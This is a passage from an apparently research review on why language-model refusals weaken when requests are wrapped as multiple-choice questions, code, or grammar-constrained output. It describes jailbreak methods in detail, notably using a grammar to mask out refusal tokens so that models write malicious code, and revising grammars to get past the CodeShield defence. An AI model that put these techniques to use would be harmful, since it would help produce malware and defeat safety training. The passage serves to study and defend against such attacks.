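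The logit lens often gives nonsense, because different layers can represent the same information differently. On some models, its top guess at most layers was often just the token the model had last read. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fixed this by adding a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = final step(A × h + b)

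Here h is the activations at that layer. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train the matrix A and the offset b to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the lens relies on information the model uses. When they removed the features that most affected the lens, the model's output tended to change a lot too.

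On multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, which has 36 layers. The jump looked the same whether or not the model usually refused the open-ended version of the question.

For the open-ended prompts, Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the token "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. The token's probability rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose further for questions that Llama mostly refused. On multiple-choice prompts, it stayed near zero at every layer.

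They conclude that a fast process for choosing a letter blocks a slower one that leads to refusal. The timing only partly supports this. In the open-ended format, refusal starts to build at layer 11, several layers before the letter appears in the multiple-choice format. If speed alone explained the result, there should be some sign of refusal between layers 11 and 15 on the multiple-choice prompts, but there is none.

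However, the lens may be unable to show such a sign. The researchers trained a separate lens for each format, and the model's final prediction on multiple-choice prompts was nearly always a letter. A lens trained to imitate those predictions is unlikely to give "I" a high probability at any layer.

The model also probably decides on an answer before the jump to a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3 8B and a smaller Llama model as they answered school science questions. Immediately after the last option, the classifiers could detect which option the model would choose. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, this early signal followed the option, not its letter. Information about the letter emerged only shortly before the model answered. In layers 15 to 18, Llama may therefore be attaching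 a letter to an option it has already chosen.

### A weaker refusal signal

The refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ, provides a check that doesn't depend on the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely Llama's activations at layer 11 aligned with it, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation:

| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
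|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

By this measure, the hazardous multiple-choice questions were nearly indistinguishable from harmless prompts in Llama. The similarity was also about the same for questions Llama usually refused in open-ended form as for those it never refused. This is better evidence that the format weakens the refusal signal itself than the flat line from the tuned lens. It also shows that the signal is already weaker by layer 11, before the letter appears.

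Even in open-ended form, the refused questions were only about a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones. They were borderline cases, so a request with a stronger refusal signal might keep more of that signal when rewritten as multiple choice. The researchers also calculated the direction from a general set of harmful prompts, which may not suit technical questions about biology or chemistry.

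The result for Qwen is much weaker. Its similarities were close to zero in both formats, and the comparison included only 67 refused questions. The order was the same as for Llama, but differences this small could easily be noise.

### Disabling the heads that promote a letter

The researchers then tried to bring refusal back by disabling part of the model. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ranked Llama's heads by how strongly each one directly promoted the letters A to D, and disabled the top ten. They tested the effect on multiple-choice questions that Llama answered correctly but mostly refused in open-ended form:

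| Probability of the first token | All heads working | Ten heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 0.77 | 0.64–0.65 |
| "I" | 0.007–0.008 | about 0.05 |

Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect.

Part of the rise in "I" is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the correct letter lost about 0.12. But if every other token had gained in proportion, "I" would have reached only about 0.012, so the heads seem to suppress refusal specifically. The effect is still small, because the correct letter remained about thirteen times as likely as "I". Llama would normally have kept answering, although the average could hide a few questions that it would now refuse.

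The heads are also too late in the model to have caused the weak refusal signal at layer 11 or the jump to a letter at layers 15 to 18. They are in layers 24 to 31, and a later layer can't change what an earlier one has already computed for the same token. They probably strengthen a letter that the model has already selected. That would fit *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which traced the prediction of the answer letter to a few middle layers and found that later ones raise its score. The experiment shows that the letter and the refusal compete near the end of the computation, but it doesn't explain most of the missing refusal.

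On Qwen, disabling the equivalent heads affected the letter much less, and the refusal signal stayed near zero.

### The instruction to answer with a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues found a much larger effect with a simpler experiment. They split the multiple-choice prompt into the question with its options, a sentence introducing it as multiple choice, and the instruction to reply with only a letter. They tested the combinations on 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice.

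When the prompt included the options but no instruction about the format of the answer, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. The introductory sentence alone left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen also settled on a letter only when the instruction was present.

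The instruction changed the refusal signal about ten times as much as disabling the heads did. Llama still showed a strong tendency to refuse with all four options in the prompt, so "multiple choice" is a slightly misleading name for the cause. A refusal can't satisfy an instruction to give only a letter, so this looks like a case of competing objectives. The experiment doesn't show whether other strict formats, such as a one-word answer with no options, would have the same effect.

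### When every option is harmful

WMDP questions ask for a fact and have one correct answer. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more openly harmful questions. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese, each asking how to do something harmful and offering four harmful answers, then translated them into English. They gave both versions to 14 models in seven formats, ranging from an open-ended question to a forced choice with further demands.

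When the models had to choose an option and explain why, the average share of responses with concrete harmful detail rose from about 5% to 52% in English and 53% in Chinese. Responses that gave only the letter of an option didn't count toward this share. The broader attack success rate, which also includes responses that endorse a harmful option without such detail, rose on the Chinese questions from 1% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 72% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much lower, at 1.7% and 5.7%.

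The answer options had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues removed them but still asked for an answer and an explanation, GPT-4o's rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31% to 8.7%. In another test on four models, they replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, and the share of severe responses fell from 27–71% to 2% or less.

This seems to conflict with the WMDP result, where the options alone left much of the refusal signal in place. But the WMDP experiment measured the first token of the reply, while Chen and colleagues measured harmful content anywhere in it. Some of that content may come from the options, which the questioner wrote and the model only had to repeat and defend. The harmless options gave the model a safe way to answer, so the low rates of harmful content with those options don't show that it had become better at refusing.

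Models often refused again when the prompt followed the forced choice with a demand for a concrete procedure. On the Chinese questions, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 78% to 6%.

The recovery was weaker on questions written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate was 99.7% on questions generated by GPT-5, compared with 5.7% on human-written ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may have been less direct or closer to the boundary of what is harmful. If so, some of them may have been reasonable to answer, and the two rates aren't directly comparable.

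For most models, an explicit option to refuse nearly removed the problem. These are attack success rates on the English questions:

| Model | Four harmful options | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The first five models must have been able to recognise most of these questions as harmful, because the questions themselves had not changed. Llama chose the refusal option only 2% of the time.

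Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with answers. On 60 new harmful questions in the same format, the attack success rate fell from 65% to 0%, and the model refused none of 60 harmless questions. An earlier attempt without the harmless examples had taught it to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions as well. The trial was small, and they didn't test whether the training carried over to any other format.

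### What a multiple-choice safety test measures

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) gave 14 models safety questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, always including a safe option among the choices. Baichuan2 13B answered every open-ended question safely but reliably picked the safe option for only 45% of the multiple-choice ones. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format could explain only a small part of this gap, because on ordinary science questions the models averaged 82% in open-ended form and 76% in multiple-choice form.

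Wang and colleagues attributed the gap between open-ended and multiple-choice safety scores to mismatched generalization. Their scoring may have widened the gap, because a model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose the safe option each time they reordered the options. But when they fine-tuned ChatGLM2 6B on safe answers to the open-ended questions, its open-ended score reached 100%, while its multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29%.

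Newer models also get different safety scores in the two formats. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared matched versions of the same questions on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The average scores, where higher is better, were:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
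| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format could change which model looked safer. On the test for sycophancy (agreeing with the user), GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice but lost by 60% to 75% in open-ended form. These tests don't measure refusal or hazardous knowledge. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers automatically and the open-ended ones with a judge model, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

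The lack of refusals in multiple choice is useful for measuring what a model knows. A model that refused would look ignorant, and its developer might underestimate the danger if someone later got around the refusals. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used WMDP as part of the evidence for releasing an open-weight coding model. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. Meta treated the scores as a measure of knowledge, and they don't show how the models respond when a user asks for dangerous help.

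Measuring refusal requires a test in which the model can refuse. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sent 52 models 398 biology requests that they should refuse for ordinary users, and let them answer freely. GPT-OSS 120B refused 47.1%, compared with 0.6% of the WMDP questions. Format can't account for the whole difference, because the BioTIER requests were different and were meant to be refused. Across the 52 models, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference that a multiple-choice knowledge test could miss almost entirely.

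A model could get a high refusal rate by refusing everything, so Marshall and colleagues also included 144 biology questions that models should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them.

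## When the output grammar leaves no room for a refusal

A model told to answer with a single letter can still ignore the instruction and refuse. Constrained decoding prevents this. Software outside the model checks every possible next token against a set of rules, called a grammar, and sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero. If the grammar describes Python programs, the model can write only Python.

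Developers use constrained decoding because other software often has to read a model's output. A recipe app that expects a list of ingredients may fail if the model puts a sentence before the list. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone got a version of GPT-4o to 93% on a test of following complicated JSON schemas, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), Google and Anthropic offer modes that work in the same way.

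### Masking and rescaling

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, given what the model has written so far, and sets all the others to zero. This is called masking. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens

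The model picks its next token from this new distribution, and the decoder repeats the process. The decoder can't set the list of allowed tokens in advance because the list changes as the output grows. In OpenAI's example, a schema requires one field, named "value", that holds a number. An opening brace is valid at the start of the output, but not once the model has started writing the field's name.

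Suppose a model receives a request that it would normally refuse, and only three tokens have any chance of coming first. A simplified grammar lets a program begin with `def`, which starts a function, or `import`, which loads a library:

| First token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a refusal | 0.96 | No | 0 |
| `def` | 0.03 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `import` | 0.01 | Yes | 0.25 |

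The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.04, so `def` gets 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 and `import` gets 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25. The model's chance of starting to refuse falls from 96% to zero.

Only the ratio between the probabilities of the two code tokens affects the result. If further refusal training raised the probability of a refusal to 0.9996 and left `def` with 0.0003 and `import` with 0.0001, masking would again produce 0.75 and 0.25. A model that almost always refuses can therefore behave exactly like one that refuses half the time when the grammar excludes refusals.

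A full Python grammar is less strict than this one. `I` is a legal variable name, so a model could write the first word of "I cannot help with that", but the second word would break the grammar. A comment or a string could still hold a complete refusal. The grammar therefore blocks the form of refusal the model has practised, but allows others that the model may never have learned.

### Harmful requests under an ordinary code grammar

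Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested how models respond when a grammar blocks their usual refusals. They took 182 and 320 requests for malicious code from two published lists and added no disguise or other jailbreak. Ten models answered each request first without a grammar constraint and then under a standard programming-language grammar. A judge model classified whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether its code did what was requested.

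These are the averages over the two lists:

| Model | Harmful answers: free → grammar | Code does what was asked: free → grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28% → 83% | 22% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 61% → 92% | 43% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% → 84% | 44% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59% → 83% | 40% → 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 67% | 35% → 33% |
| GPT-5 | 32% → 53% | 15% → 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% → 53% | 14% → 30% |
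| GPT-OSS 120B | 13% → 65% | 7% → 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% → 82% | 8% → 45% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% → 83% | 10% → 50% |

The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 36 percentage points: 27 points for the five models the researchers ran themselves and 45 for the five they accessed through commercial services. The strongest other jailbreak in the comparison, which disguises a request as a note about a change to a program, raised the share by only 16 points in the first group and 18 in the second.

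The grammar generally had the largest effect on models that gave few harmful answers without it, such as the two MiniMax models and GPT-OSS. This fits the explanation, because masking can only remove refusals the model would otherwise have made. Qwen2.5 7B already gave harmful answers to 72% of requests without the grammar, which left less room for an increase.

Fewer of the additional answers were useful programs. The share of answers whose code performed the requested task rose by 22 points on average but fell slightly on Llama 3 8B. The grammar seems to have made Llama write code on harmful subjects without producing more of the requested programs.

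Some of the rise in working code may have little to do with refusal. On the longer list, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 32% of the requests when it answered freely, but only 4% of its answers contained code that did what the request asked. It may have written many of the other harmful answers in prose. Under the grammar it had to write code, and the share of answers with working code rose to 19%. Zhang, Lu and Li didn't include a control that told the models to reply with only a program but left them free to refuse, so their results don't separate the effect of requiring code from the effect of blocking refusals.

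Errors by the judge model probably don't explain the main result. In a sample of 100 answers, the judge's ratings matched human ratings of harmfulness in 87% of cases and of whether the code did what the request asked in 85%. But the researchers didn't report agreement separately for free and constrained answers, and a judge may make different mistakes on prose and on code.

The choice of programming language made little difference to whether the jailbreak worked. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gave harmful answers to more than 70% of requests with a grammar for Python, C++ or Java, compared with less than 40% without one. All three languages are common, so the results don't show what would happen with a rare language.

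Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can already fine-tune away its refusals or remove the refusal direction, so a grammar gives them little new ability. The results matter more for company-hosted models, and they also matter for ordinary coding tools, where a developer could enforce a grammar for reliability and accidentally weaken refusals.

### Why one fixed safe reply is not enough

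GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gave fewer harmful answers under the grammar than the other models did. Zhang, Lu and Li read the answers and found that both models often wrote a placeholder statement that does nothing when the program runs, which let them decline without breaking the grammar.

This works only if the grammar permits the placeholder. When the researchers removed it from the grammar, the share of harmful answers on the shorter list rose from 55% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 53% to 64% for GPT-5-mini. A refusal written in a comment would have the same weakness, because a grammar can forbid comments and still allow almost any program.

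CodeShield, the defense that Zhang, Lu and Li propose, trains a model to respond to harmful requests with "honeypot code", which is harmless, unrelated to the request and widely varied. An attacker can't easily write a grammar that blocks this code but still allows working malware, because both use functions, loops and variables.

### How CodeShield trains a model

CodeShield teaches the model to rank three replies to a harmful request:

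refusal in words > harmless unrelated code > harmful code

The model should prefer a refusal in words to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. If a grammar rules out the refusal, masking removes that option and leaves harmless code as the top choice, so the model doesn't need to detect the grammar.

To build the training data, the researchers took 744 requests for malicious code from an existing safety dataset and used a language model to expand the set to 2,000. For each request, they collected a refusal, a harmful program that the target model had written while constrained by a grammar, and five harmless programs drawn at random from a large public collection. Each harmless program appears in two pairs, as the worse reply when paired with the refusal and as the better reply when paired with the harmful program. That makes ten pairs per request and 20,000 in total.

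The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of replies without a separate model to score them. For each pair, it calculates a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(s(better reply) − s(worse reply))

s(reply) = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

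The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the harmless program and halves that of the harmful one, the scores differ by log 4, with β set to 1 for simplicity. σ then gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

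Training that compares harmless code directly with harmful code changes the ratio between them, which masking preserves. For example, if each whole reply is treated as a single token, a refusal might have probability 0.96, harmful code 0.03 and harmless code 0.01. Without CodeShield, masking out the refusal raises the probability of harmful code to 0.75. If training keeps the refusal at 0.96 but shifts harmful code to 0.001 and harmless code to 0.039, the probability of harmful code after masking is only 0.025. More refusal training could leave it at 0.75 if it made the refusal more likely without changing the ratio of harmful to harmless code.

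### Results for safety

Zhang, Lu and Li tested CodeShield on three small models. They also trained copies that preferred refusals to harmful code but never saw harmless code as the better reply. The figures are shares of harmful answers, averaged over the two lists, first when the model answered freely and then under the grammar:

| Model | Original | Refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
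| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28% → 83% | 5% → 77% | 2% → 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% → 84% | 34% → 46% | 23% → 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 67% | 10% → 47% | 5% → 8% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, training on refusals alone made the model much safer when it could answer freely but hardly helped under the grammar. On the other two models, it reduced harmful answers under the grammar by 39 and 20 points. The training must have made refusals more likely and also made harmful code less likely relative to other code, which is unsurprising because every pair included harmful code as the worse reply. CodeShield still did far better on all three models.

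With CodeShield, Qwen2.5 7B was safer under the grammar than without it. This may be because its worst-ranked training replies were all programs written under a grammar. When the model answers freely, it can mix explanation and code in ways that were not ranked as bad in training.

The researchers also tested whether someone could get around CodeShield by changing the grammar. Another model read each response and revised the grammar to exclude the harmless code, for up to ten rounds. Harmful answers rose in four of the six combinations of model and list and fell in the other two. The highest rate was 13%. The test counts only the response from the final round, whereas a real attacker could keep a harmful answer from any round. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten rounds could be considerably higher.

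### The cost to ordinary coding

CodeShield's training also included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks, to preserve the models' coding ability. The researchers then tested the models on two standard sets of programming problems. These are the average shares solved on the first attempt:

| Model | Original | Refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
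| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

Zhang, Lu and Li call the drop in coding scores acceptable. That seems fair for the two Qwen models, but Llama lost about an eighth of its original score. The harmless code doesn't appear to be the cause, since training on refusals alone lowered every model's score slightly more. Increasing the number of harmless programs per request from one to ten tended to improve safety with almost no effect on coding.

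These problems don't resemble requests for malware, so they can't show whether CodeShield makes a model avoid legitimate security work. That mistake would be hard to notice when a grammar constrains the output. A security engineer who asked for a tool to test their own network might instead get a program that sorts a list, with no explanation. An automated system could accept the program as a success and run it.

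### A separate channel for refusals

Companies that host models can avoid this confusion by returning refusals outside the structured answer. In the three-token example, this means allowing the token that opens the refusal. That token keeps its probability of 0.96, so the model can refuse as it would in chat.

When OpenAI introduced schema-bound output in 2024, it gave refusals a separate field in the response. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, explains that refusals have their own field because they need not follow the developer's schema. An application can check that field and show the user the refusal instead of trying to read it as data.

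Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar rule for Claude. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response carries a label giving refusal as the reason it stopped. However, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* ties this label to separate classifiers that monitor the output for policy violations, and says that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Together, the guides leave unclear how software should recognise a refusal that the model writes while a schema is in force.

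Google's *Structured output*, the guide for its Gemini models, describes no separate refusal field. Google Cloud's list of reasons a response can end does include a safety label, which marks output that stopped because it might violate policy. Software can use this label to detect a blocked answer, but it doesn't necessarily give the model a place to explain a refusal.

A refusal channel gives the model a way to decline and lets software distinguish a refusal from data. This distinction matters most when the schema accepts only a number. If an app requests an oven temperature and the model would otherwise decline, the model may have to return a number anyway, and the app can't distinguish that number from a real answer.

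A model that has a refusal field may not use it. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an apology that appeared in an ordinary text field while the refusal field stayed empty. When the schema asked for a word count, the model returned zero and again left the refusal field empty. This is one informal report, but the company guides give no figures for how often models use the field when they should.

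The refusal field may not cover every kind of constraint either. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains how developers can supply their own grammar for a tool but doesn't describe a refusal field for the tool's input. A model can still refuse if it is free to reply in ordinary text instead of using the tool. GPT-5's 53% came from a test with a programming-language grammar, so it doesn't show how well the refusal field works with JSON schemas.

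Developers can also put an escape value, such as "cannot answer", in the schema itself. In the multiple-choice experiments, an option to refuse nearly eliminated the problem for most models, but schemas have given worse results. *PhantomFill* (2026) asked models to fill in forms about discussion threads that didn't contain the answers. Adding an escape value didn't stop any of the open models from inventing answers, and one small Gemma model still did so 92% of the time. Under constrained decoding, some models invented an answer in every trial even though the schema allowed them to decline. The questions were harmless, and a model might use an escape value more readily for a harmful one. Even so, an escape value is not enough if the model hasn't learned to choose it in that format.

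Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, 2026) that the schema itself can carry harmful content, so providers must check it together with the prompt.

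## Why refusal does not carry over: the explanations compared

Constrained decoding can stop a refusal without changing the model at all, because software outside the model deletes the refusal. With every other wrapper, the model was free to refuse and often didn't. The experiments suggest four explanations:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recognition | The model doesn't represent the request as harmful | Making the request easier to understand |
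| Prose-bound refusal | The model represents the harm but has learned to refuse mainly when the input looks like prose | Refusal examples in the new format |
| Competition | The drive to complete the format outweighs refusal | Dropping the demand, or allowing a refusal inside the format |
| Missing words | The wrapper removes the words that the model learned to refuse | Putting the words back, in any format |

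Wei and colleagues called the competition explanation "competing objectives". Their other failure mode, "mismatched generalization", could refer to any of the remaining three explanations, which is partly why researchers who cite it can disagree about what is happening.

The non-recognition and missing-words explanations are easy to confuse because both predict that refusal may fail when a keyword disappears from the request. But if the problem was non-recognition, the model should refuse once it has worked out the keyword, whereas it may still answer if refusal depends on seeing certain words in the user's request.

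### Which cases fit which explanation

Failure to recognize the harmful request seems a weak explanation for why ASCII art gets past refusal, even though models read the drawings badly. A model needs some idea of the hidden word to give a harmful answer about it, and teaching GPT-3.5 to read the drawings barely reduced its harmful answers. The explanation is weaker still for multiple-choice questions and tool requests, which state the request in plain English.

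A weaker version of non-recognition fits code better. A model may follow a program well enough to complete it without representing its purpose as harmful. Several models flagged their own harmful answers less often when the answers were in code than when the text was extracted from it, and small judge models caught many more code-based jailbreaks after writing out the readable parts. However, those tests asked the models for a verdict, and a model can give the wrong verdict even when its activations represent the harm.

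*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* provides the best behavioural evidence that refusal depends on a request being written in prose. It found that Llama 3.1 8B refused requests less often in JSON than in prose, even though the wording was the same. This explanation doesn't fit the results for XML, which looks nothing like prose but did not lower refusal, or for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most requests in the invented language Sylph.

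These exceptions are less damaging if refusal depends on what the model learned to do with each kind of input, and not only on how closely the input resembles prose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many datasets, each made for one purpose and with its own typical wording and layout. The model can learn to treat a dataset's layout as a cue for the behaviour it teaches, which nobody intended. In one example, models rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format. Murray and colleagues found such links in leading models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and in the open model Tülu 3.

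Their example concerns facts, but the same could easily happen with refusals. A model trained on far more coding prompts than safety prompts, as Olmo 3 was, could learn that code is something to finish. This would explain why a Python class, which is very familiar, worked better as a wrapper than most of the rarer layouts. It would explain the XML result only if XML appeared more often alongside refusals.

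The competition explanation has the most direct support, because researchers can add or remove a competing demand without changing the request. The instruction to answer with only a letter reduced refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, as did CodeMimicry's ban on refusing in GPT-4o. Most models also stopped choosing harmful options once the list of options included a way to decline.

Competition does not easily explain why some wrappers reduce refusal while demanding very little of the model. In one tool-use experiment, all eight models refused less often when they could see the tool schemas but were told to answer in words. CodeChameleon poses the opposite problem, since it discourages refusal but rarely worked on the Llama 2 models when the request was left in plain wording.

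A demand for a specific output format may prevent most of the refusal signal from forming, rather than compete with it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, removing the refusal direction from Llama's activations on multiple-choice questions left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. If a strong refusal signal had been competing with the letter, removing it should have made the letter more likely.

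The missing-words explanation fits puzzles, keywords drawn in ASCII art and requests with softened wording. It can't account for word-matched JSON, tool use or multiple choice, since these keep every word. Some puzzle transcripts also count against a strict version of it. In one, the model wrote out the restored request in full and then answered it. A looser version could still hold if training taught the model to react to words in the user's message but not in its own reply.

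An experiment could isolate the effect of a missing word. The prompt would ask in ordinary prose, "How do I bake the food made from flour and water?", instead of drawing "bread" or hiding it in an anagram. This question has no unusual format, no puzzle and nothing to complete. If a harmful request with a similar paraphrase drew as few refusals as the puzzle did, the missing word would be enough to explain the puzzle's success.

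The causes can also strengthen one another. Scrambling the words helped CodeChameleon far more when the surrounding instructions were code than when they were ordinary text. If the causes were independent, scrambling should have helped by roughly the same amount in both cases.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Success rates can't show whether a model that answers a wrapped request has represented it as harmful. Activations can help if researchers look at the right token. In a chat model's input, the user's request is followed by a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

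The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful requests it had refused and, separately, over harmless requests it had answered, then compared its mistakes with these two averages. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template that follows the request, each kind of mistake was closer to the average for requests that had received the same response. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness by the end of the request and refusal slightly later.

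Resemblance alone doesn't show that the two signals have different functions, so the researchers also intervened. They used the difference between the averages at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Then they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request like "How do I bake bread?", the correct answer is "No", which is also a plausible way to begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

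Either direction could also make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals 94% of the time at its best setting, and the refusal direction caused them 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

When the researchers deleted the template tokens but left the harmful request unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. This supports a form of prose-bound refusal in which the model has learned to respond partly to the layout of a chat.

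The same study tested three kinds of jailbreak on prompts that had succeeded. These are the shares of successful jailbreak prompts that still registered as harmful at the end of the request:

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimised string added to the request | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Request placed in a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |

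Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, the measure correctly identified 100% as harmless on Llama 2, 79% on Llama 3 and 92% on Qwen2, so it was not flagging every request as harmful.

Failure to recognize harm can explain many of the persuasive prompts, and nearly half of the template prompts on Qwen2, but hardly any of the others. The study didn't test code, data formats, ASCII art or puzzles, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for wrappers. The results do show that a model can answer a request it has represented as harmful, and that jailbreaks differ in how often this happens.

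The same two measurements would help separate the explanations for wrapped requests. A weak harmfulness signal would point to non-recognition. A strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal would rule out non-recognition and leave prose-bound refusal or competition. Researchers could then separate those two by adding or removing the demand to complete the format. With a puzzle, they would also have to track both signals through the reply, since the model may not work out the hidden word until it is replying.

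### Code prompts inside Llama 3

Liang and colleagues examined a model's internal activations as it processed code wrappers. They collected 50 CodeMimicry prompts that Llama 3 8B had answered and 50 that it had refused, and had DeepSeek-R1 write 50 harmless code prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token in every layer and plotted them in two dimensions.

The three groups overlapped up to about layer 15. From layer 16, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful jailbreaks stayed mixed with harmless code. Both plotting methods, principal component analysis and t-SNE, showed this separation. The width of the gap in the t-SNE plot means little, because t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances.

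They then measured each group along a refusal direction specific to code:

refusal direction = mean activation (refused code) − mean activation (harmless code)

The refused prompts scored higher along this direction than the harmless ones. That result was guaranteed, because the direction runs from one group's average to the other's. A direction built this way from two random batches of the same kind of prompt would also show a gap between them.

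Only the position of the successful jailbreaks is informative, and they fell close to harmless code in every layer. If the line reflected only chance differences between two batches, a third batch should fall about halfway along it. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, although they had only 27 refused prompts for that model.

They interpret the overlap as a failure to distinguish harmful code from harmless code. The measurement can't establish that, because it comes from the last token of the prompt. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a model mainly represents there whether it will refuse. Successful jailbreaks and harmless prompts could therefore overlap because the model is about to answer both. The paper warns against treating such similarities as evidence that the model fails to recognize harm. A measurement at the end of the request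 might have shown the successful jailbreaks lying near the refused ones.

The groups may also differ in wording. Liang and colleagues sorted the prompts into refused and answered, and the purpose may have been more explicit in the refused ones. Comparing pairs of prompts with the same request and nearly the same text, one refused and one answered, would remove much of this problem.

Liang and colleagues also changed the model's activations while it was running, using the difference between the refused and successful groups. Shifting the successful prompts towards the refused ones made Llama refuse more of them, especially near layer 16. When they steered prompts that the model had refused, it completed code with harmful content. The direction therefore influences the response. But a push along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause a refusal, so the test doesn't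 establish which of the two signals the jailbreak had weakened.

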